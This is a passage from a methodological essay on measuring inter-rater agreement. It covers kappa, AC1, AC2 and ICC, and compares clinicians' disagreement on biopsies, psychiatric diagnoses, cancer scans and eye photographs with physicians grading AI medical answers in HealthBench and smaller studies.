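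Xu and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.96 and conclude that the rubric's guidelines were clear. They chose AC1 over kappa because the ratings were heavily skewed. That is a sound reason, but an AC1 of 0.96 on such data cannot show that the two raters would recognise the same bad statements. They publish no kappa and no agreement figure for the "invalid" class.

The paper's counts suggest that agreement on the invalid class may have been very poor. It mentions five invalid cases out of 200 in one place and five invalid statements out of 100 in another. If the 200 are labels, two for each statement, then each invalid statement received that label from only one rater. Agreement on the invalid class would be zero and kappa would be slightly negative, but AC1 would still be 0.95 (author's calculations). All five failed on the same required part, the "object", which the paper names as a major source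 of disagreement.

Xu and colleagues also tested three AI judges. Two gave every statement the top score. The third, GPT-OSS, had AC1 values of 0.91 and 0.93 with the two experts, close to the 0.94 the paper reports between the experts in that comparison. But this close agreement did not guarantee that GPT-OSS could make the distinctions the experts made. The experts rated statements from well-established cases clearly higher than those from recent ones (2.66 against 2.35 overall), while GPT-OSS's ratings showed no significant difference.

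Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, give enough detail to examine both sides of the argument. They used a language model to break Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues, with a summary, the facts and the judge's reasoning for each. Two experts with PhDs in tax law independently scored the output for 28 issues from 20 judgments on nine five-point scales. AC2 was at least 0.93 on every scale. Weighted kappa, reported in an appendix, ranged from −0.11 to 0.74 and was undefined for one scale on which both experts gave only 5s.

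The kappa of −0.11 is for the form of the summaries, where the experts gave 22 of the 28 the same score. The published averages imply that one expert gave four 4s and the other gave two, with 5s everywhere else, and they never gave a 4 to the same summary. Piccioli and colleagues rightly argue that kappa is unstable in such data. If one of the second expert's 4s had gone to a summary that the first expert also gave a 4, kappa would have been 0.26 (author's calculation).

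But the AC2 of 0.98 for the same scores is no better as evidence of agreement about quality. On a five-point scale with quadratic weights, a 4 against a 5 gets 94% of the credit for full agreement. Treating 4 and 5 as two separate labels gives an AC1 of 0.74. Two experts who tossed a coin between 4 and 5 for every summary would reach an AC2 of about 0.94 (author's calculations). The high values show that neither expert thought the summaries were bad, but not that the experts could tell a good summary from a slightly better one, which matters if a developer wants to use the scores for training.

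Kappa was more informative where the scores varied more. Quadratically weighted kappa was 0.74 for the legal language of the issues and 0.48 for whether an issue was stated at the right level of generality.

For another task, Piccioli and colleagues used what amounts to class-specific agreement. Each expert listed the legal issues in the 20 judgments without seeing the model's list. One listed 47 and the other 37, and all 37 were on the longer list. Their agreement was 2 × 37 / (47 + 37) = 0.88. Kappa would make no sense here, because nobody can count the issues that both experts correctly left off their lists.

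### Verbal labels

Many papers describe agreement statistics in words, usually taken from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977. On this scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary.

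The labels are especially misleading for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013) reports that one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so their agreement was moderate by kappa and substantial by AC1. The two doctors who never flagged the same answer would be in almost perfect agreement by AC1.

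Vanbelle and colleagues advise against describing kappa values with labels such as "fair" or "substantial". They add that the acceptable level of agreement depends on the purpose, and that the labels leave out the uncertainty in the estimate. In their example with five obstetricians, kappa is 0.45 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.67, which runs from fair to substantial.

### Averages and discussions

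An intraclass correlation for a panel's average overstates the reliability of one expert's labels. A value of 0.75 for the average of three raters corresponds to 0.50 for a single rater, and the same value for the average of ten corresponds to 0.23 (author's calculations).

Agreement also becomes meaningless if researchers calculate it after the raters have discussed their differences. Suppose the doctors in the skewed set meet, settle all ten splits and record the results. Kappa rises from 0.44 to 1.00. The discussion may have improved the labels, but the 1.00 shows only that it ended in agreement. It doesn't predict how well two doctors working alone will agree on the next 100 answers. To find out how reliable the discussed labels are, researchers would have to compare them with labels from a second pair of doctors who had separately labelled and discussed the same answers.

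The two tax lawyers trained together before scoring. They discussed ten judgments, labelled ten more independently, and used the disagreements to improve their guidelines. They then scored a separate set of judgments without consulting each other. Their agreement is therefore that of trained experts using those guidelines, and it may not apply to lawyers who have only read them.

### The choice of answers

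Measured agreement on labels, like the reliability of scores, depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose an evaluator adds 50 answers with obviously lethal advice to the skewed set, and both doctors flag every one. Kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.86 and agreement on the unsafe class from 0.50 to 0.92 (author's calculations), even though the doctors still disagree about the same ten answers.

A sample can also be too uniform. If the evaluator removes 60 of the answers that both doctors called safe from the skewed set, kappa falls to 0.33 (author's calculation). Agreement on the unsafe class stays at 0.50, because it doesn't depend on the number of such answers.

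The best sample for estimating reliability resembles the answers on which the labels will be used. If unsafe answers are so rare that such a sample would contain almost none, the evaluator can include more of them, but should report how they were chosen and estimate agreement at their normal rate.

### What a study should report

A table of counts showing how often the raters gave each combination of labels is the most informative thing a study can publish, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from it. If there are too many raters for one table, the study should publish the individual ratings, or at least how often each rater used each label and the agreement between each pair of raters.

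The main text should then give:

- raw agreement, and agreement on each class that matters for the decision
- at least one chance-corrected statistic, with its full name and any weights
- a confidence interval for each figure
- the number of answers, the number of raters, and how many raters saw each answer
- whether each figure describes one rater or an average
- whether the raters worked independently, and what training they had
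- how the researchers selected the answers

A study can report both kappa and AC1, as long as it also reports the counts and nobody treats the two statistics as interchangeable. Where they differ greatly, the study should report which labels the raters disagreed about.

Researchers also need to check how their software calculates the confidence interval. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that several common packages use a standard error valid only for testing whether kappa is zero, which tends to make the interval too narrow. They also show how to choose a sample size. If raters call about 35% of cases abnormal and raw agreement is around 0.80, estimating that agreement to within five percentage points takes 144 cases with three raters, or 95 with eight. A study of agreement on a rare class would need many more cases, because only cases that at least one rater assigns to that class carry information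 about it.

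## How often clinicians agree about the same patient

Medical researchers measured disagreement between doctors long before anyone asked doctors to grade AI. In 1947, five radiologists looking for tuberculosis on chest films disagreed with one another 35% of the time and with their own earlier readings 20% of the time, according to Schmid, Raunig and colleagues (2021), in *Radiologists and Clinical Trials*. Studies like this usually address a narrower question than whether an AI answer is good, but in some of them the same doctor judged the same case twice, which researchers studying AI answers have rarely arranged.

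### Breast biopsies

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 pathologists in eight US states each read 60 slides from a set of 240 biopsies. They chose among four diagnoses: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, a preinvasive growth inside the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. Three internationally recognised specialists set the reference diagnoses by each reading every slide alone and then settling their differences in four day-long meetings.

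The pathologists matched the reference diagnosis in 75.3% of 6,900 readings, with agreement of 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia. They gave atypia a milder diagnosis 35% of the time and a more serious one 17% of the time.

The overall figure would be higher in an ordinary laboratory, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many slides with atypia and DCIS. In practice, nearly a quarter of biopsies show invasive cancer and 4% to 10% show atypia. With that mix, the same pathologists would agree with the reference diagnosis about 85% of the time (author's calculation).

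In a follow-up study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, 49 pathologists reread the same slides at least nine months later. The table combines the two studies.

| Diagnosis | Pathologist matches reference | Panel member, reading alone, matches reference | Pathologist matches own earlier reading | Two pathologists match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 91% | 84% | 77% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% | 53% | 43% |
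| DCIS | 84% | 97% | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% | 92% | 89% |

For atypia, pathologists disagreed with their own earlier reading 47% of the time and with another pathologist 57% of the time. About four-fifths of the disagreement between pathologists would therefore remain even if they all had the same habits and standards (author's calculation). Clearer definitions might make each pathologist more consistent, but persuading the strict ones to be more lenient would do little to reduce disagreement.

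Agreement on atypia is low partly because it has a neighbouring category on each side. Elmore and colleagues explain that breast tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant, and that the categories impose boundaries on it. Suppose the categories are equally wide and a reader's error has a standard deviation of half that width. The reader will then classify 80% of cases from an end category correctly, but only 61% from a middle one. Halving the width of the middle category lowers its figure to 37% (author's calculations, assuming normally distributed errors and cases spread evenly within each category). Category width probably matters here, because pathologists classified DCIS correctly 84% of the time even though it also has a neighbour on each side.

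The pathologists had some idea of when they were likely to be wrong. They matched the reference in 79% of the readings they felt more confident about and 60% of the others. Asking people who grade AI answers how sure they are would be an easy way to choose which answers get a second opinion, although it would miss many errors. Experience helped only modestly. Pathologists who saw at least 20 breast cases a week matched the reference 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw fewer than five.

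A patient who receives a diagnosis needs to know how often the panel would confirm it. The ASCO Post reported a later analysis of the same 6,900 readings, in which the panel would have downgraded half of the atypia diagnoses and a fifth of the DCIS diagnoses. The panel might be wrong in these cases, however. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses do.

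### Psychiatric interviews

Regier, Narrow and colleagues tested criteria for the fifth edition of the American manual of mental disorders at eleven academic centres (*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, 2013). Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, without knowing any previous diagnosis. The interviews were four hours to two weeks apart (*Part III*).

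Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). For major depression it was only 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.35. On average, about 30% of patients at the four adult sites that studied depression had the diagnosis. At that rate, a kappa of 0.28 means the clinicians agreed on 70% of patients, but the second clinician confirmed only half of the first one's depression diagnoses (author's calculation).

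The criteria for depression had not changed from the previous edition, so new criteria can't explain the low figure. Regier and colleagues point to patients with several disorders at once. One clinician may diagnose PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder in the same patient, while another thinks PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They then agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three. At the Houston site, kappa was 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for depression. Graders of AI answers could disagree in the same way if one doctor marks a missing warning as a fault in both completeness and safety, and another counts it only once.

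Trials for the previous edition had avoided much of this difficulty by using carefully selected patients and structured interviews, and often by having two clinicians rate a video of the same conversation. Structured interviews can still produce very high agreement. *Navigating young minds*, a study of a Greek interview schedule for children, reports a kappa of 0.84 for major depression, though from only 18 interviews. In an ordinary clinic, clinicians can reach different diagnoses by asking about different things, which a fixed list of questions prevents, so the lower figure is a better guide to how often a second opinion would differ.

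Agreement also varied between hospitals. For mild neurocognitive disorder, kappa was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at UCLA, a difference too large to be due to chance. Similarly, when doctors from one institution grade AI answers, how much they agree may not predict how much doctors elsewhere would.

These trials can't show how much of the disagreement came from the clinicians. A patient might describe the past month differently on Tuesday than on Friday, and two good clinicians would then hear different evidence. Experts who review a saved AI answer all see the same answer.

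### Scans in cancer trials

Schmid and colleagues conclude from seven decades of studies that a reasonable benchmark is for two expert readers to disagree on 25% to 40% of images. This is a rough guide, because the studies covered different diseases and used different numbers of categories and measures of agreement. Clinical trials of cancer drugs give more detailed evidence, because two radiologists commonly read every patient's scans independently and a third settles any disagreement that affects the result.

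Radiologists reading the same scans can appear fairly reliable on one question and quite unreliable on another. Beaumont and Iannessi (2023), in *Can we predict discordant RECIST 1.1 evaluations in double read clinical trials?*, analysed five lung cancer trials with 1,724 patients and 17 radiologists. Two radiologists assessed each patient using RECIST, a set of rules for deciding from scans whether tumours are shrinking, stable or growing. In 21.0% of patients they disagreed about whether the disease had progressed, and in 41.0% about when it had progressed. They disagreed about the best response to treatment in 28.8% of patients, and about the date of the first response in 48.8%.

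Fixed cutoffs cause some of these disagreements. Under RECIST, a 20% increase in tumour diameter can count as progression. Schmid and colleagues describe a patient for whom one reader calculated a 19.7% increase and recorded stable disease, while the other calculated a 20.1% increase in a single brain tumour and recorded progression, which would have counted as a treatment failure. A rubric criterion such as "mentions all the important side effects" can create the same problem when an answer mentions nearly all of them.

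Radiologists can agree closely when they measure the same tumour, with an intraclass correlation as high as 0.991, but they agree less about which tumours to measure. A patient may have dozens, and each radiologist chooses a few to follow. Beaumont and Iannessi found that in 36% to 58% of patients, depending on the trial, the two readers had chosen some of their target tumours in different organs.

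Schmid and colleagues advise against having one radiologist choose the tumours for both readers in a trial. This could raise agreement, but the result would then depend on one person's choice, and the second reader could no longer correct a bad one. They also object to letting readers discuss a case before recording their assessments. An evaluator would make the same mistake by showing a second doctor the faults the first had found in an AI answer. The two doctors' scores would be closer, but the second would be less likely to find anything new.

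### Eye photographs and a changing reference standard

Diabetic retinopathy is eye damage caused by diabetes, and doctors grade it from photographs in five steps: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs. They then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

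The discussion changed the majority grade on only 113 photographs, or 6%, and the weighted kappa between the grades before and after was 0.91. But the changes were concentrated among the 125 photographs that the specialists finally graded as mild. Before the discussion, 62 of these had a majority grade of mild and 58 had been graded as healthy. In 97 of the 113 changes, the new grade was more serious (author's calculations from the published counts).

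Borderline cases can't fully explain such a one-sided pattern. Mild retinopathy may show up only as a few microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are easy to miss. If one specialist sees them and two don't, the majority grade is "none", even though the one specialist was right. A separate group of three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of the differences between their majority grade and the specialists' consensus, more than any other cause. Discussion lets the specialist who saw the microaneurysms point them out to the others. It can't help when all three miss the same thing, because the specialists discussed only photographs they had disagreed on.

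The specialists also changed their standards as they talked. The official definitions didn't settle some cases, such as whether a photograph with many haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease, so they agreed on more precise definitions. All three said afterwards that they had been more exacting than doctors usually are in practice. The final grades therefore reflect stricter definitions as well as fewer oversights, and another panel might have defined the grades differently. Krause and colleagues did not test this, but suggest comparing panels as a next step.

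The choice of reference grades also affected how much an AI model seemed to improve. Krause and colleagues compared an earlier model, adapted to use sharper images, with their final one. They measured each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthier one. For moderate or worse disease, the AUC rose from 0.978 to 0.986 against the majority grades. Against the discussed grades, which were better labels, it rose from 0.960 to 0.986, about three times as much. Both models are long out of date, but noisy labels can still hide differences between current models.

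### Case specificity

A doctor's performance also varies from case to case. Borgohain and Mariathas trace the idea of "case specificity" to Elstein and colleagues, who found in 1978 that a physician's performance on one case did not predict their performance on the next. Norman and colleagues (2006) measured the effect in 6,342 medical students and found that about 80% of the error variance was at the level of individual test items. A student who handles a case of chest pain well may do badly on a rash, so a single case is weak evidence of general ability.

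Borgohain and Mariathas found that 81.8% of the variance in HealthBench's physician grades remained after they accounted for physicians' leniency and differences between rubric criteria. They call this "strikingly consistent" with the students' 80%, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. The 80% is a share of the error in the students' scores, whereas the 81.8% is a share of all the variation in the grades, including real differences in quality between answers.

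Case specificity is one reason why medical schools test clinical skills with many short stations. At each station the student examines or interviews a different patient, often an actor, while an examiner scores the performance. Suppose one examiner's score at one station has a reliability of 0.20, and 80% of the error comes from students doing unusually well or badly at particular stations. The other 20% comes from the examiners, and each station has its own. These figures are invented, apart from the 80%, which follows Norman and colleagues. The reliability of the students' average scores would then be as follows (author's calculations):

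| Stations | Examiners at each | Scores per student | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.83 |

Adding a second examiner at each of ten stations raises reliability only from 0.71 to 0.74, while using those extra examiners to run ten more stations raises it to 0.83. Extra stations are still the better choice if the proportions are reversed and 80% of the error comes from examiners. In that case, a second examiner at each station raises reliability from 0.71 to 0.81, and ten more stations raise it to 0.83. Each new station brings a new patient and a new examiner, so it reduces both kinds of error.

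This advantage can disappear if the same examiner follows a student through every station, because extra stations can't correct for that examiner's opinion of the student. A school also has to write the extra stations and find time for them. Adding questions is easier when testing an AI system, which can answer another hundred in minutes.

### From images to AI answers

After correction for chance, agreement was about 0.66 for pathologists reading slides and 0.36 for physicians grading AI answers in HealthBench (author's calculations). One would expect less agreement on AI answers, because a pathologist chooses one of four diagnoses, while a doctor grading an answer may have to check a dozen statements, notice what is missing and decide how much each fault matters. The raw disagreement rates are similar. Pathologists differed from the reference, a panel's consensus, in 24.7% of readings,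 and physicians split on 22.5% of HealthBench cases. But HealthBench physicians gave only yes-or-no grades, and 77% of those were passes, so they would often have agreed by chance. The comparison somewhat favours the pathologists, because a panel's consensus is a steadier standard than one other doctor's opinion.

Disagreement about AI answers is also harder to predict than disagreement about eye photographs. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to use features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion to predict which HealthBench cases physicians would disagree on. Their best model had an AUC of 0.58, where 0.50 is chance. They cite a 2019 study that reached 0.78 for photographs of diabetic retinopathy. An evaluator can therefore predict with some success which eye photographs need extra readers, but can predict less reliably which AI answers need a second doctor.

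Borderline cases cause more disagreement in both settings. Physicians agreed most about AI answers that were clearly good or clearly bad. Part of this pattern is automatic, because when two graders disagree, the answer's pass rate is 50% by definition. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded each physician's own grade from the estimate of an answer's quality, the pattern remained but explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

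The failure of majority votes on eye photographs probably carries over more directly, because a wrong dose in the middle of a long answer is as easy to miss as a microaneurysm. If three doctors each have an independent 40% chance of noticing the error, at least one will flag it 78% of the time, but a majority will flag it only 35% of the time, which is worse than one doctor alone (author's calculation). An evaluator looking for dangerous answers should therefore check every flag, even if only one doctor raised it.

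Another advantage of images is that later evidence sometimes shows whether a reading was correct. *RECIST 1.1 assessments variability* notes that tissue samples or the patient's survival generally confirm what a cancer scan showed, although too late to help the radiologist. Such outcomes don't always answer the original question. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 specialists reviewed ten difficult biopsies from women who later had benign tissue removed and whose next mammogram was normal. These results suggest that the women didn't have cancer, but they can't show whether the cells in the first biopsy were atypical.

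Evaluators can rarely check AI answers against an outcome, but they can partly make up for this by planting known errors, such as a changed dose, and counting how many doctors notice them. They can also copy the breast pathology researchers by showing doctors some answers twice. Repeating 50 answers in a set of 500 adds only 10% to the grading work.

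## Physicians grading AI answers

According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese-language benchmark, 262 physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion can add up to 10 points to an answer's score or, if it describes a fault, subtract up to 10.

An AI judge normally applies these criteria, but physicians also graded a large set of answers so that OpenAI could check the judge. They recorded only whether an answer met a given criterion, and did so for 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, not for the thousands that apply to just one.

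*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared three AI graders on HealthBench and found that they agreed far more often on question-specific criteria than on shared ones. If physicians do the same, they would agree more on the full rubrics than on the 34 shared criteria. But a specific criterion helps only if its author foresaw the error. HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, uses case-specific rubrics (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

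### The variance analysis

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 grades that 186 physicians gave to 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. They counted a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and divided the variance of these labels into three parts.

| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

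The physician component, which was small, reflects differences in how leniently physicians grade. The criterion component reflects the fact that answers meet some criteria more often than others. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as a combination of pattern noise and occasion noise.

That interpretation overstates the noise, because the model has no term for the answer being graded. If physicians agreed on every case and exactly half the answers met each criterion, the physician and criterion components would be zero and the residual would be 100%. The 81.8% residual therefore includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in quality between answers.

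### The reliability of one physician's grade

The pass rate and the rate of disagreement are enough to separate the two approximately. Physicians passed 77% of cases. Two physicians who passed answers at that rate without reading them would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time. Pairs of physicians who graded the same case actually disagreed 22.0% of the time. The reliability of one physician's grade is therefore about

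1 − 0.22 / (2 × 0.77 × 0.23) = 0.38

This is a single-rater ICC. The variance of all the labels is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177. Two labels that disagree differ by 1, so the variance between physicians grading the same case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.110. The other 0.067 is the variance between cases, which is 38% of the total (author's calculations). The chance-corrected agreement of 0.36 given earlier for HealthBench is slightly lower because that calculation used the share of cases where graders split (22.5%), and a case with five graders counts as split even if only one dissents.

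By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 would take seven physicians per case. Most HealthBench cases have two, which gives a reliability of 0.55. Failing grades are less reliable than passing ones. If one physician says an answer meets a criterion, a second will agree 86% of the time, but if the first says it doesn't, the second will agree only 52% of the time (author's calculations). A developer who trained a model to avoid everything one physician had failed would be training it partly on objections a second physician wouldn't share.

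By these figures, roughly two-thirds of the residual is disagreement, and about a third is differences between answers that physicians tend to agree on. The exact split depends on whether the model allows for a physician being strict about one criterion and lenient about another. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this, it accounted for more than half of what had been the criterion component. The differences that physicians agree on can also include any bias they share.

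Even 0.38 overstates reliability for some purposes, because part of the agreement comes from criteria that nearly all answers meet or nearly all fail. One physician's reliability in telling apart answers graded on the same criterion is only about 0.3, and reaching 0.80 would take 8 to 11 physicians (author's calculation).

Borgohain and Mariathas's 2.4%, like the "ICC" in L2-Bench, is the raters' share of the variance. Their 0.38 is the figure to compare with the clinician ICC of 0.43 in MedHELM, another set of medical AI tests, and it is close. Borgohain and Mariathas instead compare the 2.4% with 0.43 and suggest that yes-or-no grading may explain the gap.

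### Where physicians disagree most

The physicians differ so little in leniency that replacing the strictest and most lenient graders would hardly reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the overall disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

Disagreement varied somewhat more with the subject of the criterion. Physicians disagreed in 30.0% of cases about whether an answer sought missing context, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 19.2% of those about how an answer expressed uncertainty. Medical specialty made little difference. The disagreement rate was 20.8% in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology, and no two of the 26 specialties differed significantly after correcting for multiple comparisons.

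Physicians also disagreed about as often on cases within their own specialty as on cases outside it. This is weak evidence against matching experts to questions, because the data don't include physicians' specialties. Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the kinds of cases they had graded.

Missing information had the clearest effect. The disagreement rate was 28.0% for conversations with missing or ambiguous information and 13.2% for clear ones, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when information was missing or ambiguous (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Uncertainty within medicine about the right answer had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.82 to 1.25). A likely explanation is that physicians who don't know which treatment is best can still agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. But if it's unclear from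 the conversation whether the patient is pregnant, one physician may assume that she isn't while another fails the answer for not asking.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most disagreement is "structural", partly because the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of its variation. That is too pessimistic. With two graders, a case either splits or doesn't, so even knowing the exact odds of a split in each case would leave most of the variation unexplained. If graders had split on the conversations with missing information only as often as they did on the clear ones, the number of splits in this part of the data would have fallen by about 31% (author's calculation), enough for a developer to notice.

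The 31% is an upper estimate of what better questions could achieve, because the missing information may not have caused all the extra disagreement. These conversations may have differed in other ways, including the criteria that physicians applied to them. Supplying the information would make the benchmark less realistic, because real patients leave things out and a good system should ask about them. An evaluator could instead tell graders what a good answer should do when information is missing.

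### Average scores for a system

One physician's grade is poor evidence about a single answer, but a system's average can still be precise. Suppose an evaluator can pay for 500 grades. Grading 500 cases once each gives the pass rate a standard error of

√(0.177 / 500) = 0.019

Grading 250 cases twice each gives

√((0.067 + 0.110/2) / 250) = 0.022

Grading each case a second time halves the error from disagreement between physicians, but the result then depends more on which cases happen to be in the sample. Matching the precision of 500 single grades would take 345 cases with two grades each, or 690 grades (author's calculations).

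The calculation assumes that each case comes from a different conversation. Grading fifty conversations on ten criteria each would also produce 500 grades, but they would provide less information because each set of ten would concern the same answer.

It also assumes that many physicians share the work, so that strict and lenient ones balance out. If one physician grades everything, their leniency adds an error of √0.0043 = 0.066, however many cases they grade. The total standard error is then 0.068, more than three times as large as before. It falls to 0.028 with ten physicians grading 50 cases each, and to 0.021 with fifty grading ten each (author's calculations). Leniency accounts for only 2.4% of the variance of one grade, but for nearly all the error in the average when one physician grades every case. This error matters mainly when a system must meet a fixed standard.

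### The OMNI pilot

In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) tried a broader approach than yes-or-no criteria, using a rubric with ten dimensions, including accuracy, safety, empathy and recognition of uncertainty. Assessors rate the answer on each dimension using a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or mark the dimension as not applicable. They start at the lowest rating and move up only if the answer has no fault that rules out a higher one, so the rating depends on the most serious fault they notice.

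Fifteen doctors and pharmacists used the rubric in four settings:

- answers to 50 health questions from Reddit, including replies by users whom the forum had tagged as physicians
- health images and videos
- answers to pharmacists' continuing-education questions
- letters from oncologists to family doctors

Three or four assessors rated each item without being told which AI model had produced it. They gave 9,600 ratings of 250 items in total. Two assessors chose the same option 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the setting. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the two positive options and the two negative ones, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. AC2, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, ranged from 0.49 to 0.80.

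Cornelisse and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that assessors often differed in the strength of their opinion, not its direction. But merging options raises agreement even among people who choose at random. Suppose assessors ignored the answers and chose "strongly agree" 45% of the time, "agree" 35%, "disagree" 10%, "strongly disagree" 5% and "not applicable" 5%. Two of them would choose the same option 34% of the time before merging and 66.5% after, when their AC2 would be 0.60 (author's calculations, with invented percentages).

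All three results fall within the ranges from the pilot. The published agreement figures can't rule out that the assessors were guessing, although their 4,010 written comments suggest they weren't. An ICC or a weighted kappa for each dimension would be more informative.

AC2 also leaves out the "not applicable" ratings, which made up more than half of the ratings for referencing and for avoiding coerciveness in the oncology letters. If one assessor thinks a letter should cite sources and another thinks referencing doesn't apply, AC2 doesn't count their disagreement about what makes a good letter.

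The assessors had no answer key and were instructed to imagine an expert answer first, then compare the AI's output with it. Eight of the fifteen later said they had been only "somewhat confident" in forming one. All fifteen were investigators on the study, so clinicians using the rubric for the first time may agree even less. The assessors were all willing to use the rubric again, but this is weak evidence for the same reason.

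The pilot's comparisons between models need similar caution. The significance tests treated every rating as independent, even when several assessors had rated the same answer. On the continuing-education questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 on safety with an adjusted p-value of 0.04, but the difference might not be significant in a test that accounted for multiple ratings of the same answer. Cornelisse and colleagues describe the comparisons as a source of hypotheses.

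### Why small studies report higher agreement

Most studies of AI answers in medicine are smaller than HealthBench. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies that appeared up to July 2025. At least 47 used five or fewer evaluators, and 22 of those used only one or two. In 51 studies, all the evaluators were clinicians from one specialty (author's tallies from the published table).

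Several small studies report much higher reliability than HealthBench's 0.38. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), five specialists rated chatbots' answers about diabetic kidney disease. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two specialists rated answers about sexually transmitted infections. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), three surgeons rated answers to questions about a German guideline on oral cancer. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026), two physicians scored AI diagnoses of written patient cases in Polish and English.

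| Study | Answers | Raters | ICC for one rater | ICC for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 252 | 5 | 0.55–0.86 | 0.86–0.97 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 180 | 2 | 0.79–0.95 | 0.88–0.97* |
| Vollmer and colleagues | 900 | 3 | 0.48–0.91* | 0.74–0.97 |
| Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues | 360 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Ranges cover the different rating scales in each study, and asterisks mark the author's calculations.

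Some of the high reliability values come from averaging several raters' scores. In the kidney study, the ICC for empathy was 0.552 for one specialist and 0.860 for the average of five. Yu and colleagues set 0.75 as the threshold for acceptable reliability. All six scales passed when the five specialists' ratings were averaged, but accuracy, empathy and overall quality fell short for a single rater. Vollmer and colleagues report reliability only for averaged ratings, and their 0.737 for clarity corresponds to about 0.48 for one surgeon.

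But most of the single-rater values are still far above 0.38, partly because the answers in these studies differed widely in quality. In the diagnosis study, average scores ranged from about 11 out of 24 for Bielik, a small Polish model, to 19 for GPT-5. The published confidence intervals imply that scores also varied by about 4 points within a single model and language, even after adjustment for the difficulty of each patient case (author's calculation).

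If the true scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, an ICC of 0.972 would imply a typical rating error of about 0.85 points. With the same physicians and the same rating error, the ICC would be 0.85 if the true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, and 0.58 if it were 1 point (author's calculations). An evaluator comparing several leading models therefore can't rely on an ICC from a study that included much weaker ones.

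Differences between questions can have the same effect. Vollmer and colleagues found that the question accounted for 70.9% of the variance in accuracy scores, because most models answered some questions well and others poorly. Surgeons who noticed this difference in quality would agree closely about the answers without necessarily agreeing about which model was best.

The other main reason is that raters often worked from a shared answer key. For the diagnosis study, two physicians wrote a scoring sheet for each case, and a family physician with more than ten years' experience checked it. The sheet listed the plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the necessary tests, the final diagnosis and whether the patient needed to go to hospital. The raters mainly compared the AI's answer with this sheet. They agreed almost completely on the hospital decision, with a kappa of 0.980.

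An answer key settles disagreement between physicians in advance rather than removing it. If two other physicians had written the key, they might have listed different tests, and the raters would have applied that key just as consistently. An evaluator could measure how much this matters by having a second team write keys for some of the cases and comparing the scores.

The oral cancer study is consistent with this explanation. The surgeons saw a reference answer taken from the guideline, which they could use to judge accuracy and comprehensiveness but not clarity. A single surgeon's ratings had a reliability of about 0.89 for accuracy, 0.91 for comprehensiveness and 0.48 for clarity (author's calculations). However, the AI models differed much less in clarity than in accuracy, which could also explain the lower reliability for clarity.

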